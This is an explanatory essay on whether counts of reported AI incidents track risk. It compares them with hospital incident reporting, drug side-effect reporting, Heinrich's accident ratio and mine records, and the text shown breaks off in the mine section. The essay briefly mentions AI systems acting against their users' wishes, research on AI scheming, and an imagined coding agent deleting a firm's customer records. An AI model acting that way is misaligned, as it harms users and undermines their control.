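# Can counts of reported AI incidents be trusted as a measure of risk?

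## What a count of incidents does and does not measure

An AI incident count is a tally of events in which an AI system caused harm or could have caused it. Volunteers, research groups, companies and governments compile these counts. Hospitals, airlines and nuclear regulators have kept similar records for much longer, mainly to learn from small failures before large ones happen. Many readers also use the AI counts to judge how dangerous AI is becoming.

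The number of reported AI incidents is rising. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the yearly survey by Stanford University's institute for human-centered AI, gives 362 incidents for 2025, up from 233 for 2024. The figures come from the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive that opened in 2020, where the yearly number had stayed under 100 until 2022. The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026) reports that the Loss of Control Observatory, a British monitoring project, logged more than 300 cases of AI systems escaping their users' control in July 2026, almost twice the June total. Booth (2026), a reporter at TIME, wrote that AI's potential to cause harm had become clearer, then immediately discussed the AIID's growth.

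If the number of reported AI incidents doubles, the danger may have doubled, but Santoro (2026) points out in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* that the same increase could come from better reporting, better detection, or twice as many deployed systems. A separate problem, which better reporting would not fix, is that most of the events counted may have little to do with the rare ones that could kill many people.

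### The counts and their vocabulary

Counts of AI incidents come from four kinds of source. News-based databases collect press coverage of AI failures; the main ones are the AIID and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The Loss of Control Observatory gathers posts on X in which users describe AI systems acting against their wishes. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading AI developers, publish figures on misuse and harmful conversations that they detect on their own services. The European Union's AI Act and a California law on frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) require some companies to report serious incidents to the authorities.

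An *incident*, in the broad sense, is an event in which a system caused harm or could have. A *near miss* is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Databases differ on whether near misses count as incidents. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) explains that the AIID's editors accept "an alleged harm or near harm event", so near misses are counted together with injuries. The OECD reserves "incident" for events that led to harm and uses "hazard" for those that plausibly could. A delivery robot that stops just short of hitting a child would therefore be an incident in the AIID and a hazard under the OECD's definitions.

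*Exposure* is the amount of activity in which incidents can happen, such as patient days, miles driven or model runs. The *incident rate* is the number of incidents per unit of exposure, whether or not anyone reports them. The *reporting fraction* is the share of those incidents that end up in the count. The *report rate* is the number of reports received per unit of exposure, which equals the incident rate multiplied by the reporting fraction. The two rates are easy to confuse because people can often see only the report rate.

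Choosing the unit of exposure takes some judgement. For AI in hospitals, Santoro considers three possible units, which are model outputs, clinical decisions in which a clinician responds to an AI recommendation, and patient encounters during which an AI system is running. A single hospital stay can trigger hundreds of outputs, so the same ten injuries would look much rarer per output than per encounter.

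### From event to entry

Mengesha and colleagues distinguish six filters that an event must pass through before it is counted. An imagined case shows how much each can remove. Suppose an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, deletes part of a small firm's customer records on a Friday night.

Before an incident can be counted, somebody has to notice it. If the agent deleted only dormant accounts, perhaps nobody ever will. Somebody then has to attribute the loss to AI, which is hard because the agent was working under an engineer's login and the logs carry the engineer's name. A record of the event also has to exist and survive, but the transcript of the agent's session may expire within weeks. The firm then has to disclose the incident, but it could lose customers by doing so and has no obvious reason to tell outsiders. *Scheming in the wild* (2026),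 the method paper behind the social-media count, gives confidentiality as one reason why professional developers may be unable or unwilling to share transcripts.

If the engineer posts about it anyway and a trade journalist writes it up, the article still has to reach the database through a contributor who happens to read it or an automated news feed. Finally, an editor or a classifier decides whether the story fits the database's definition of an incident.

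That last decision can produce an entry that represents no event, or one that represents hundreds. In December 2026 OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* listed as a hazard a set of interviews in which Elon Musk warned of human extinction, although no AI system had done anything. A few months earlier the same monitor had recorded the news of the Observatory's 300-odd July cases as a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026). *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, cautions that one product can also generate many incidents and that repositories may record related events separately. It recommends reading the totals as numbers of reported incidents, not distinct failures.

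The reporting fraction is the product of the pass rates at the six filters, so moderate losses compound. If each filter lets through 70% of incidents, about 12% are counted (0.7 to the sixth power). At 50% each, fewer than 2% are. Some incidents are also more likely to be missed than others. Mengesha and colleagues contrast an American chatbot whose shocking output goes viral, which will almost certainly get an entry, with a credit-scoring model in a non-English-speaking country that penalises people from certain postcodes. No claimant has the money to sue over the credit model, no journalist writes about it, and the lender eventually replaces it without anyone having identified the pattern.

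Pass rates also change over time. They depend on *detection effort*, which is how much people monitor, test or search for incidents, and on *reporting culture*, which is how willing and able people in an organisation are to report them. They also depend on press interest. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a study of AI insurance that builds an index from several incident counts, warns that public attention raises the AIID's numbers and that investment in detection raises those of OpenAI and Anthropic.

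### Three factors behind one number

Put together, these quantities give an identity:

**count = exposure × incident rate × reporting fraction**

The number of incidents that occurred is exposure times the incident rate. Multiplying that number by the reporting fraction, the share of incidents that someone counted, gives the reported count. This is exact only if every entry records one real event and no event appears twice. If the count also includes duplicates or mere warnings, the reporting fraction is no longer a true share and could exceed one.

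Suppose people use a chatbot 10 million times in a year, and one in every 10,000 uses leads to an incident. That makes 1,000 incidents, and if 10% of them reach a database, the count is 100. The next year, use doubles to 20 million, the incident rate stays the same, and the share reported rises to 15% because newspapers have taken an interest. There are now 2,000 incidents, and the database has 300 of them. The count has tripled, though the chatbot is as safe per use as before.

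The public is still worse off in that example, since twice as many incidents occurred. That total matters for deciding how many crisis counsellors to hire, while the rate matters for deciding whether the new version of the chatbot is worse than the old one. The tripled count measures neither. A count can also hide an increase in risk. If the incident rate doubles while the fraction reported halves, perhaps because such failures are no longer news, the count stays the same.

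Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, conclude that incident databases cannot measure risk without further data on how widely people use the systems and how often they report incidents. The AIID's count rose from 233 to 362, a factor of 1.55, and any changes in use, risk per use and reporting rate that multiply to 1.55 fit that rise equally well. Growth in use alone could explain it. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that weekly users of chatbots in the United States rose from about 34 million in January 2024 to about 243 million in December 2025. But chatbots are only part of what the AIID covers, so the comparison is suggestive at best.

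The same researchers have tried to separate the factors for one kind of harm. They estimated how many conversations about suicide or self-harm with American users involved a chatbot encouraging the idea or failing to discourage it. For exposure, they started from OpenAI's published figure that about 0.15% of its weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. They applied that share to all chatbots, which gave roughly 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. For harm, they used OpenAI's own grading of its models' answers to estimate that the share of undesired responses fell from about 60% to about 8% by the end of 2025. That gives around 2.4 million conversations with undesired responses in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

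Harm therefore grew by a factor of about 1.7 while exposure tripled, so harm per conversation fell by nearly half. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AIID rose from two to twelve. If the other estimates are right, the identity implies that the reporting fraction rose by a factor of between three and four. I would not rely on that estimate, because twelve entries is a small number and some of them describe safety tests or general trends instead of single conversations.

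The estimates rest on data from one company, OpenAI, which graded its models on challenging conversations. This probably inflates the estimates, which run into the millions, more than it distorts the trend. When the researchers allowed for such uncertainties, their model gave a 59% probability that exposure had risen while harm per conversation fell, and about a 10% probability that both had risen. The remaining cases were inconclusive.

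Few other harms have even this much data. The OECD offers a substitute on the front page of its monitor, where it reports incidents as a share of all AI news and notes that the share has fallen. Using a share corrects for the boom in AI coverage, but the volume of news is a poor measure of exposure, because a burst of product announcements would lower the share without making anyone safer.

### Many incidents, few that could become catastrophes

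Suppose someone solved all of this and produced a complete count with a known exposure. It would still not be a measure of *catastrophic risk*, the probability, over a stated period, of an event with mass casualties or comparable damage. For that, one also needs the *escalation probability* of each type of incident, meaning the chance that an incident of that type develops into a catastrophe. Then:

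**catastrophic risk ≈ the sum, over all incident types, of expected number × escalation probability**

Strictly, the sum is the expected number of catastrophes, which is almost the same as the probability of at least one when the sum is small.

In a hypothetical year, there are 1,000 incidents of a type that never escalates, such as chatbots inventing refund policies, and two incidents of a type with a 1% chance of escalating. The example assumes that every incident is counted, so gaps in reporting don't affect it.

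| | Harmless type | Dangerous type | Count | Catastrophic risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First year | 1,000 | 2 | 1,002 | about 2% |
| Harmless type doubles | 2,000 | 2 | 2,002 | about 2% |
| Dangerous type doubles | 1,000 | 4 | 1,004 | about 4% |

If incidents of the dangerous type double, the risk doubles but the count rises by only 0.2%, too little to notice on a chart. The count nearly doubles when the harmless type doubles, even though the risk stays the same.

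A count could still be a useful signal if minor accidents and disasters rose and fell together, for instance because the same careless testing led to both. Whether they share causes in this way is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by industry.

The 1% in the example is invented. Real escalation probabilities are hard to find, although the US nuclear regulator calculates something close to them for *precursors*, incidents that complete part of a known path to a severe accident. These probabilities can also change. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write the expected loss from an AI system as the probability of a failure, times the probability that the failure turns into harm, times the average severity of the harm. The second probability depends on how much the system does without human approval. Their example is Knight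 Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after a faulty software update, before its staff could stop the orders. An incident count would include this as one event. Their framework is theoretical and concerns harm in general, not catastrophe, but the same reasoning applies to catastrophic risk. If companies give AI agents more authority and less supervision, the risk can grow while the number of failures stays flat.

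Some dangerous types of event may not appear in the count at all. An event that happens on average once in a hundred years, and always ends in catastrophe, adds about one percentage point to the risk of catastrophe every year, though most years' counts won't include one.

Interpreting any incident count, whether it covers hospital patients, refinery workers or chatbot users, therefore requires knowing which events get counted, what besides a change in the danger can raise or lower the count, and how the counted events relate to the severe ones.

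## Hospital incident reports compared with patient records

Hospitals are one of the few places where researchers can measure the reporting fraction directly. Staff who see something go wrong with a patient's care are supposed to file an incident report. Nurses and doctors also keep notes on every patient as part of routine care, and these notes often show that something went wrong even if nobody filed a report. For example, they may record an unplanned second operation. Researchers can read the notes for a sample of patients, list the incidents they find, and check how many were reported.

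### Two checks against the records

In *Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents*, Sari, Sheldon and colleagues (2007) compared incident reports with patient records at a large English hospital. They took a random sample of 1,006 admissions from the first five months of 2004. Five trained nurses searched the notes for 18 warning signs, such as an unexpected death or an unplanned return to the operating theatre. Doctors then read the notes that had at least one sign and judged whether an incident had occurred, defined as any unintended event in a patient's care that caused harm or could have.

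The notes and the reporting system together revealed 324 incidents. Staff had reported 54 of them, or 17%. Of the 136 incidents that harmed a patient, they had reported six, or about 4%.

Staff therefore reported 48 of the 188 harmless incidents, or about a quarter, which is probably an overestimate. Near misses often leave no trace in the notes, so the reviewers will have missed some that nobody reported. The published numbers allow a rough correction. The reviewers found only 27 of the 48 harmless incidents that staff had reported, or 56%. If they also found 56% of the harmless incidents that nobody reported, there were about 300 in all, and staff reported roughly 16% of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches. It assumes that the reviewers were equally likely to find an incident whether or not staff had reported it, which is doubtful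 here. Even after the correction, staff were almost four times as likely to report a harmless incident as a harmful one.

The comparison covered a single hospital, but that hospital sent more reports to the national database than most. Some hospitals log infections in a separate system, so Sari and colleagues repeated the comparison without infections. The share of all incidents that staff had reported rose to 24%, but the share of harmful incidents they had reported stayed at about 5%.

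A larger American study found much the same. The inspector general's office of the US health department (HHS OIG) randomly sampled 780 of the nearly one million Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Medicare is the public insurance programme that mainly covers Americans over 65. Reviewers screened the patients' records, and physicians who read the suspicious ones identified 302 events in which medical care had harmed a patient. This definition excludes near misses but includes unpreventable harm, such as a bad reaction to a correctly prescribed drug.

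The inspectors then asked the hospitals whether each event was in their incident reporting systems, and published the answers in HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012). All 189 hospitals that replied had such a system, and their replies covered 293 of the events. Staff had reported 40 of these and left the other 86% unreported.

### Which events staff left out, and why

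In the American sample, staff had reported only two of the 18 events that ended in death or permanent disability. The unreported deaths included one from septic shock and four from heavy bleeding in patients who had received blood thinners.

Staff had reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 events involving catheters, such as infections. A fall happens at a particular moment and is hard to mistake for anything else, while a catheter infection develops over days in someone already ill. Many hospitals also train their staff to report falls. Some of the administrators HHS OIG interviewed worried that this difference in reporting skews safety work towards falls and away from slower, more complicated harms such as blood clots.

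HHS OIG also asked hospitals to explain each missing report. For 62% of all events, administrators thought that staff had not seen the event as something to report. Possible reasons were that nobody had made an obvious mistake, or that the harm was a known side effect or very common. Another 25% were events of a kind that staff usually report. Administrators guessed that staff had been short of time or had assumed that a colleague would report the event.

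If the administrators were right, staff did not think of most of the unreported events as incidents, and fear of punishment explains less of the gap than one might expect. But the administrators were guessing at other people's motives roughly two years after the event, and managers may be slow to suspect that staff are afraid. Sari and colleagues list fear of blame and litigation, lack of time and lack of feedback among the reasons for not reporting that earlier research had identified.

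Neither study gives an exact reporting fraction. Some American hospitals may have lost old reports or withheld them for legal reasons, in which case 86% is too high. Record review also has weaknesses. A Dutch study, *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, calls it the most useful method for estimating how often patients come to harm, but says it is slow and expensive and gives little chance to question the people involved. Reviewers can also disagree. In the English study, pairs of nurses agreed on 84% of the records they both screened, and pairs of doctors on 90%. Errors of this size could move the estimates by some percentage points, but they could not raise 14% to a large majority.

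HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018 and published the results in 2025 as *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 events. They had not captured 49% of the events, and the inspectors could not tell for another 16%, which leaves about 35% definitely captured. That is higher than the earlier 14%, but the new study counted events captured in hospitals' other surveillance systems as well as in incident reports. HHS OIG's overview, *Adverse Events*, describes the results as similar to the earlier ones. The most common explanation was also the same: staff did not consider what had happened to be harm, which was the case for 46% of the missing events.

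Hospitals underreported harm events even when rules required them to report. A companion study, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examined 94 events that hospitals had captured internally. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to an outside authority, and they reported five. Fifteen is a small number, but the hospitals already knew about these events.

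### Better-led wards, more errors

A low reporting fraction would matter less if it were the same everywhere, because we could still compare two hospitals, or two years, by their reports. The best-known evidence that it differs comes from Amy Edmondson, who studies organisations at Harvard. In the early 1990s she joined a team measuring medication errors in hospitals. Her task was to find out whether nursing units with better leadership and teamwork made fewer errors. She expected that they did.

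*Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (Edmondson, 1996) reported that, across eight hospital units, the error rate was higher where nurses rated their manager and their unit more highly. The highest rate was more than ten times the lowest, according to CIO Insight's *Organizational Behavior*.

Edmondson's explanation is that the detected error rate depends on both the number of errors and people's willingness to talk about them. Suppose a nurse gives a patient twice the prescribed dose, notices an hour later, and the patient is fine. If the manager treats mistakes as a normal part of difficult work, the nurse will probably mention the error, and an investigator can count it. If the manager humiliates people, the nurse may keep quiet. Edmondson thought that willingness to talk may be the stronger influence where errors have serious consequences.

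To test this, she had a second researcher interview and observe the staff without knowing the error rates or her hypothesis. The units differed greatly in openness. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* describes authoritarian units where managers tended to wear business suits and a nurse who had made a mistake felt treated "like a two-year-old who had been bad". In the more open units, managers often wore scrubs and discussed their own mistakes. Nurses in the two units with the most recorded errors described mistakes as natural and normal to document.

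Eight units is a very small sample, though, and nobody knew how many errors each unit had actually made. The well-led units may have had sicker patients who needed more drugs, which would have created more chances for error. The study shows that units with ten times as many recorded errors can be the safer ones, but not how much of that difference came from reporting and how much from real errors.

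### Report rates across English hospitals

England has far more data. From 2003 the National Health Service (NHS) collected incident reports in a national database, the National Reporting and Learning System. Hospitals filed about 67,000 reports in roughly the first two years and almost 1.1 million a year by 2013. The health regulator used each hospital's report rate as one sign of its safety.

Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, tested whether that made sense. For 2011, they calculated the number of reports per 100 admissions at each acute trust (an NHS organisation that runs one or more general hospitals) and compared these rates with other information about the trusts. The table gives some of the rank correlations, which run from −1 to 1, where 0 means no relationship.

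| Measure | Correlation with report rate | Statistically significant? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Death rate, adjusted for how ill patients were | −0.01 | No |
| Patients' ratings of their care | 0.09 | No |
| Staff had seen an incident in the past month | 0.09 | No |
| Staff had reported an incident in the past month | 0.18 | Yes |
| Staff thought the trust encouraged reporting | 0.26 | Yes |
| Staff thought the trust punished people involved in incidents | −0.18 | Yes |

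Trusts with many reports had neither more nor fewer deaths than expected. The rows on staff are more informative because they include the share of staff who had seen an incident, which is the closest measure here to an incident rate. That share had no clear relationship with the number of reports, but encouragement and fear of punishment did, which fits Edmondson's explanation.

The pattern is still weak. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for only about 7% of the variation in trusts' rankings, and Howell and colleagues tested nine survey questions, which made a chance correlation more likely. Death rates are also a crude measure of safety, since most people who die in hospital die of their illness. The findings on lawsuits don't help, because the paper's text describes a negative association between claims and reports of harm, while its table shows a positive one.

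Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) had compared the same kinds of data when the national system was new. Report rates were higher where staff surveys indicated a better safety culture, but again they were unrelated to death rates. According to Howell and colleagues, the earlier team attributed the lack of a link with outcomes to the low level of reporting at the time. By 2011 reporting had grown enormously and there was still no link with deaths, which settles the question of whether low reporting was the reason.

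Howell and colleagues found a partial exception in reports of incidents in which a patient died. Trusts with higher death rates filed slightly more of these reports (a correlation of 0.16, at the edge of statistical significance). A count of only the most serious events may therefore contain a little information about danger that the full count does not, although deaths made up fewer than one in 500 of that year's reports.

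Some people in the field treat a high report rate as a good sign. Airline data offer some support, since carriers with more incidents have sometimes had fewer deaths. In the English data, however, a high rate indicated a somewhat more open culture, which does not necessarily mean a safer hospital.

Trusts still report incidents at very different rates, from 9 to 124 per 1,000 bed days at acute trusts in NHS England's *Quarter 4 2025/26 (January, February, March 2026)* (2026). A bed day is one patient occupying a bed for a day. Some trusts treat sicker patients than others, but that is very unlikely to explain a fourteenfold difference. NHS England warns that a low rate may reflect under-recording and a high rate a more open culture.

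General practice is an extreme case. In the same three months, 573 of England's 6,235 practices recorded at least one incident in the national system, and the other 91% recorded none. The research review *Patient safety in primary care* cites an estimate of two to three safety incidents per 100 consultations. At that rate, a practice that sees 5,000 patients in three months would have at least 100 incidents, so a count of zero is almost certainly wrong.

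### More reports from a safer hospital

The number of incident reports can rise while care improves. In an invented example, a hospital provides 100,000 bed days of care a year. In the first year it has 50 incidents per 1,000 bed days, and staff report 10% of them. The managers introduce a better system for checking prescriptions, which lowers the incident rate by a fifth. They also start thanking people who file reports and telling them what happened next, and the share reported rises to 15%. Incidents fall from 5,000 to 4,000 a year, but reports rise from 500 to 600.

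| | First year | Second year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bed days | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Incidents per 1,000 bed days | 50 | 40 |
| Incidents that occurred | 5,000 | 4,000 |
| Share that staff reported | 10% | 15% |
| Reports | 500 | 600 |
| Reports per 1,000 bed days | 5 | 6 |

Managers received 100 more reports even though patients suffered 1,000 fewer incidents. Dividing by bed days, the usual correction for exposure, does not remove this discrepancy, because reports per bed day also rose by a fifth.

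The example depends on a low initial reporting fraction. Going from 10% to 15% multiplies the count by 1.5, and the incident rate would have to fall by a third to cancel that out. At a hospital where staff already report 90% of incidents, another five percentage points would raise the count by less than 6%. In the record reviews, the fractions were 14% and 17%, so at real hospitals a modest change in reporting habits can affect the count more than a large change in safety.

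The managers of a real hospital would know its number of bed days and reports, but not the three rows between them in the table. To fill those in, they would need to review a sample of patient records every year, which Sari and colleagues recommend that hospitals consider doing routinely. HHS OIG has done such reviews nationally, and its estimates do not depend on anyone's willingness to report. It found that 27% of Medicare patients had suffered harm in October 2008. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events in Hospitals* puts the figure for October 2018 at about a quarter. The methods were not identical, so the small difference means little.

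### What happened when England changed the form

Between 2021 and 2024 the NHS in England replaced its old incident database with a new service called Learn from Patient Safety Events. The change was something like an accidental experiment, because the software and the questions were new but hospitals treated patients much as before.

NHS England's *NRLS to LFPSE Transition Report (January 2021 to December 2024)* (2026) compares monthly averages from the old system, up to September 2023, with those from the new one in the second half of 2024.

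| Physical harm to the patient | Old system, per month | New system, per month | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 144,163 | 149,026 | +3% |
| Low | 52,780 | 68,544 | +30% |
| Moderate | 6,160 | 11,660 | +89% |
| Severe | 642 | 1,199 | +87% |
| Fatal | 558 | 1,273 | +128% |

The combined monthly numbers rose by about 13%, but the number of fatal incidents more than doubled. NHS England considers it unlikely that harm really increased this much, and offers other explanations. In the old system, somebody checked the harm grading before the data became available, whereas a report now enters the national database as soon as staff submit it. People unfamiliar with the new form may choose the wrong grade. The mix of organisations sending reports has also changed.

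These explanations are plausible, but NHS England has not measured how much each contributes, and nobody could tell from the reports alone whether deaths had also really increased. The episode also weakens the case for ignoring minor incidents and counting only serious ones. The most serious category changed the most here, because someone has to judge how serious an incident was and whether it led to the death, and the new system changed how people made that judgement.

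Exposure figures can also be wrong. In April 2026 NHS England corrected its previous quarterly publication, *Quarter 3 2025/26 (October, November, December 2025)* (2026), because staff had left two months of ambulance contacts out of the three-month total. Dividing by only about a third of the contacts would have made ambulance trusts' report rates look roughly three times their true level.

### Publicity and drug side effects

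Drug regulators also collect voluntary reports. A doctor who suspects that a medicine has harmed a patient can notify the national regulator, whose staff look for patterns. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had estimated the share of side effects never reported to such systems, and the median estimate was 94%.

Because so many cases go unreported, a burst of publicity could raise the count dramatically without any change in the drug. Something like this happened in New Zealand after a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of a thyroid medicine in 2007 but kept the active ingredient the same. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) describes how the authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in 30 years, then more than 1,400 in 18 months amid heavy media coverage.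 Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but the change in inactive ingredients probably did not cause most of the increase.

Such cases have led many researchers to assume that any official warning sets off a wave of reports, but Hoffman and colleagues (2014), in *Stimulated Reporting*, found that US Food and Drug Administration safety alerts had no visible effect on reports for most of the 100 drugs they studied. They compared the number of reports before and after each alert, and then did the same around a sham alert, a date on which nothing had happened. Reports rose after 21 of the real alerts and 25 of the sham ones, though a few drugs did show a clear jump after the real alert.

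The two findings are compatible because an official notice reaches fewer people than months of television coverage. Publicity may explain a rising count, but anyone who relies on this explanation should check whether reports rose after the publicity.

### Reports as a way to find hazards

*Improving the Value of Patient Safety Reporting Systems*, by Pronovost, Morlock and colleagues, draws on their experience of running a reporting system for intensive care units and concludes that hospitals should stop using reports as a measurement altogether. A valid rate needs a reasonably accurate number of events and a known number of patients at risk. Hospitals define events differently, and for most types of event it is unclear who was at risk. An unknown share of events also goes unreported, and that share varies between hospitals, over time, by type of event, and with how much harm the reporter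 thinks the event did.

If the fraction of incidents reported were low but constant, a trend in reports would still reveal a trend in incidents. But the fraction varies in all these ways at once, so Pronovost and colleagues argue that changes in reporting inevitably hide changes in the number of incidents. The contents of a report can also be unreliable. In one case, the reporter mentioned in the written description that the patient had died but ticked the box for "no harm".

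"Inevitably" may be too strong. If a hospital's reports of one well-defined event increased fiftyfold in a week, somebody should investigate, whatever the reporting culture. And if researchers can estimate from record reviews what fraction of events gets reported, they can in principle correct the counts. The argument does hold when people compare yearly totals without such an estimate, which is how they commonly use these data.

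Kaveh Shojania, a Canadian physician and patient safety specialist, takes a similar position in a PSNet interview, *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011). He estimates that reports capture perhaps 5% of the events they should. He also thinks staff report the wrong events. Falls are probably the most common subject of reports at most hospitals, but they are so frequent and well understood that investigating each one in detail would teach very little. A detailed investigation is worthwhile for a rare event, such as a surgeon operating on the wrong leg.

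Shojania told an interviewer that a 30% rise in a hospital's reports in one year was probably a good sign, because it suggests that staff are more engaged. He certainly did not believe it meant the hospital had become less safe. But he expected the increase to fade unless managers fixed the problems that staff reported, since people who never hear back eventually stop reporting. If he is right, a later fall in reports could mean that staff have given up, and a manager who reads it as progress would be making a serious mistake.

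Neither Shojania nor Pronovost wants hospitals to abolish reporting. Pronovost and colleagues call individual reports "golden nuggets" that can expose a specific hazard. One hospital in their project learned from reports about devices that measure pressure inside the skull that staff did not know enough about using them, and it improved its training. The hospital could do this without knowing what fraction of such events was reported, because a single credible report can prove that a hazard exists.

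*The Rise of Patient Safety-II*, a reply to researchers who want to move away from studying failures, defends incident reports on similar grounds. The same kinds of harm recur year after year in many countries, and reports have helped show how hospitals could redesign their systems to reduce these harms. But Pronovost and colleagues acknowledge that most of the evidence for this benefit is anecdotal, and in the 2012 American study only five of the 40 reported events led a hospital to change its policies.

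Counting reports can also make hazards harder to find. Woodward (2026), in *Myths related to incident reporting*, points out that health services use the number of reports to decide what to work on. Reports come mainly from nurses and cover what is easy to report, so a problem with a handful of reports may get less attention than a less important one with thousands. NHS England's *Data principles* for the new system warns that presenting the figures inappropriately could discourage staff from recording incidents, much as bonuses for low injury numbers have done in some industries.

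Pronovost and colleagues discuss a way to set priorities without relying on raw totals. For each type of event or hospital department, the odds that a reported event caused harm are divided by the average odds across all types or departments. If 30% of reports across the hospital involve harm, the average odds are 30 to 70, or about 0.43. If half the reports from the operating theatres involve harm, the odds there are 1, and the ratio is about 2.3. A high ratio suggests that the operating theatres have few safeguards to keep an error from harming the patient once it has occurred.

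This ratio is closer to an escalation probability than any total is, and it doesn't require a figure for exposure. But it still depends on what staff report. If surgeons never report harmless slips, their ratio will be high even if their theatres have excellent safeguards. The ratio also measures how often errors lead to harm of any kind, from a bruise to a death, and harm to one patient at a time is much smaller in scale than a catastrophe.

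The researchers disagree about how much attention near misses deserve. Pronovost and colleagues doubt that collecting large numbers of them is worthwhile, because hospitals investigate few and act on even fewer. Shojania holds that how much a hospital can learn from an incident does not depend on whether the patient was harmed. A nurse who catches a tenfold overdose just before the injection may have exposed the same flaw that kills someone the following month. Hospital reports are poor evidence on whether minor events generally share their causes with fatal ones, because most of the serious events are missing from them.

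## Whether minor accidents predict fatal ones in mines and airlines

A death in a mine or a plane crash is much harder to overlook than a wrong dose on a hospital ward. Mine and airline records, unlike hospital reports, can therefore be used to test whether the places with the most minor accidents are also the places where people die.

The belief that minor accidents predict fatal ones goes back to Herbert William Heinrich, an American who worked in insurance and published *Industrial Accident Prevention* in 1931. He estimated that of every 330 accidents, 300 injure nobody, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. Safety trainers usually draw these numbers as a triangle with the major injury at the top. *Pyramid Power* (Rebbitt, 2014) describes how some safety professionals still build entire programmes around it.

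### Where the ratio came from

Nobody can check Heinrich's ratio because nobody has been able to find his data. Manuele (2011), in *Reviewing Heinrich*, compared the four editions of the book and found that the first three describe the source only as "a most interesting and absorbing study". The fourth, published 28 years after the first, mentions a study of more than 5,000 cases. Heinrich also had 75,000 insurance and factory records, but he used those for a separate claim, that unsafe acts by workers cause 88% of accidents.

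If the 5,000 cases followed the ratio, more than 4,500 of them were accidents that hurt nobody. Manuele doubts that companies kept files on so many, and thinks the database never existed. That is only an inference, but Heinrich was also unsure of the number. *Discussing Heinrich, Part 1* (2011), a safety blogger's notes on the second edition, cites a passage where Heinrich wrote that nobody would probably ever know exactly how many accidents cause no injury. Twenty pages later, he gave a quite different ratio, 1 to 82 to 2,553.

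Heinrich also defined "major" more broadly than most readers assume. He counted an injury as major if someone reported it to an insurer or a state compensation commissioner, and as minor if it needed only first aid. Most of his major injuries were not deaths, fractures or lost limbs. Manuele describes a safety director who believed that one death and 30 injuries requiring days off work had confirmed the ratio, although Heinrich would have counted all 31 as major.

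Heinrich also changed his claim about the causes of the 330 accidents. In the first edition they "all have the same cause". In the second they are "similar" and "of the same kind", and from the third edition on they also involve the same person. Manuele objects that, by Heinrich's ratio, a construction worker who steps backwards into an unguarded opening on the tenth floor would have ten chances in eleven of escaping unhurt.

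A defender of Heinrich could answer that a ten-storey fall is not similar to a stumble on the pavement and has its own ratio. The blogger reads Heinrich this way, and adds that nobody who noticed the word "similar" would expect fewer slips and trips to prevent refinery explosions. This reading makes Heinrich's idea more sensible, but it gives up the single ratio that made him famous.

### Three claims in one triangle

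People have used the triangle to support three claims. The first is that the ratio of minor to major accidents is constant, so a manager could predict deaths from the number of cut fingers. The second is that minor and major accidents share causes, so the manager could learn something about deaths by investigating cut fingers. The third is that reducing minor accidents also reduces major ones.

Some of these claims can be true while others are false. Suppose forklifts in a warehouse drive too fast, so they often crush toes and occasionally kill somebody. The minor and major accidents share a cause, and slowing the forklifts down would make both rarer. But giving workers steel-capped boots instead would reduce crushed toes without reducing deaths.

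The idea of a constant ratio between minor and major injuries has the least support. Rebbitt collected later studies, which found from 10 to 19 minor injuries for each major one, though their definitions probably differed too. In Britain, one food manufacturer had 48 events without injury for each injury it had to report to the authorities, while a construction business had 3,569. British national surveys found about 12 less serious injuries per major one in 1990 and about 20 in 1995–96. Even Paul Difford, who defended Heinrich against Manuele by arguing that nobody had proved Heinrich wrong, does not believe in a universal ratio.

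The general shape does hold up. *Serious work accidents and their causes* (2015), an analysis of European accident data, notes that most countries' statistics form some kind of pyramid. But this is weak evidence that mild and severe accidents are connected, since almost any list of accidents will contain more mild ones than severe ones. Paper cuts are more common than electrocutions in offices, for example, but preventing paper cuts would not prevent electrocutions.

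### What happened at 27,446 mines

The best evidence for a link comes from American mines. *Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) used the reports that mines must file with the federal mine safety regulator. Both researchers worked at the US government's National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health. Their data covered 27,446 mines that were active for at least two consecutive years between 2000 and 2012. Nearly half were sand and gravel pits, and about a fifth were coal mines.

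For each mine and year, they counted four types of incident and checked whether anyone died at the same mine the following year. Deaths were rare, and the data contained only 668 cases in which a mine had at least one death in a year. They then used a statistical model to estimate an odds ratio for each type of incident, the factor by which one additional incident multiplies the odds of a death the next year. Because deaths are rare, an odds ratio of 1.10 means the chance of a death is about 10% higher.

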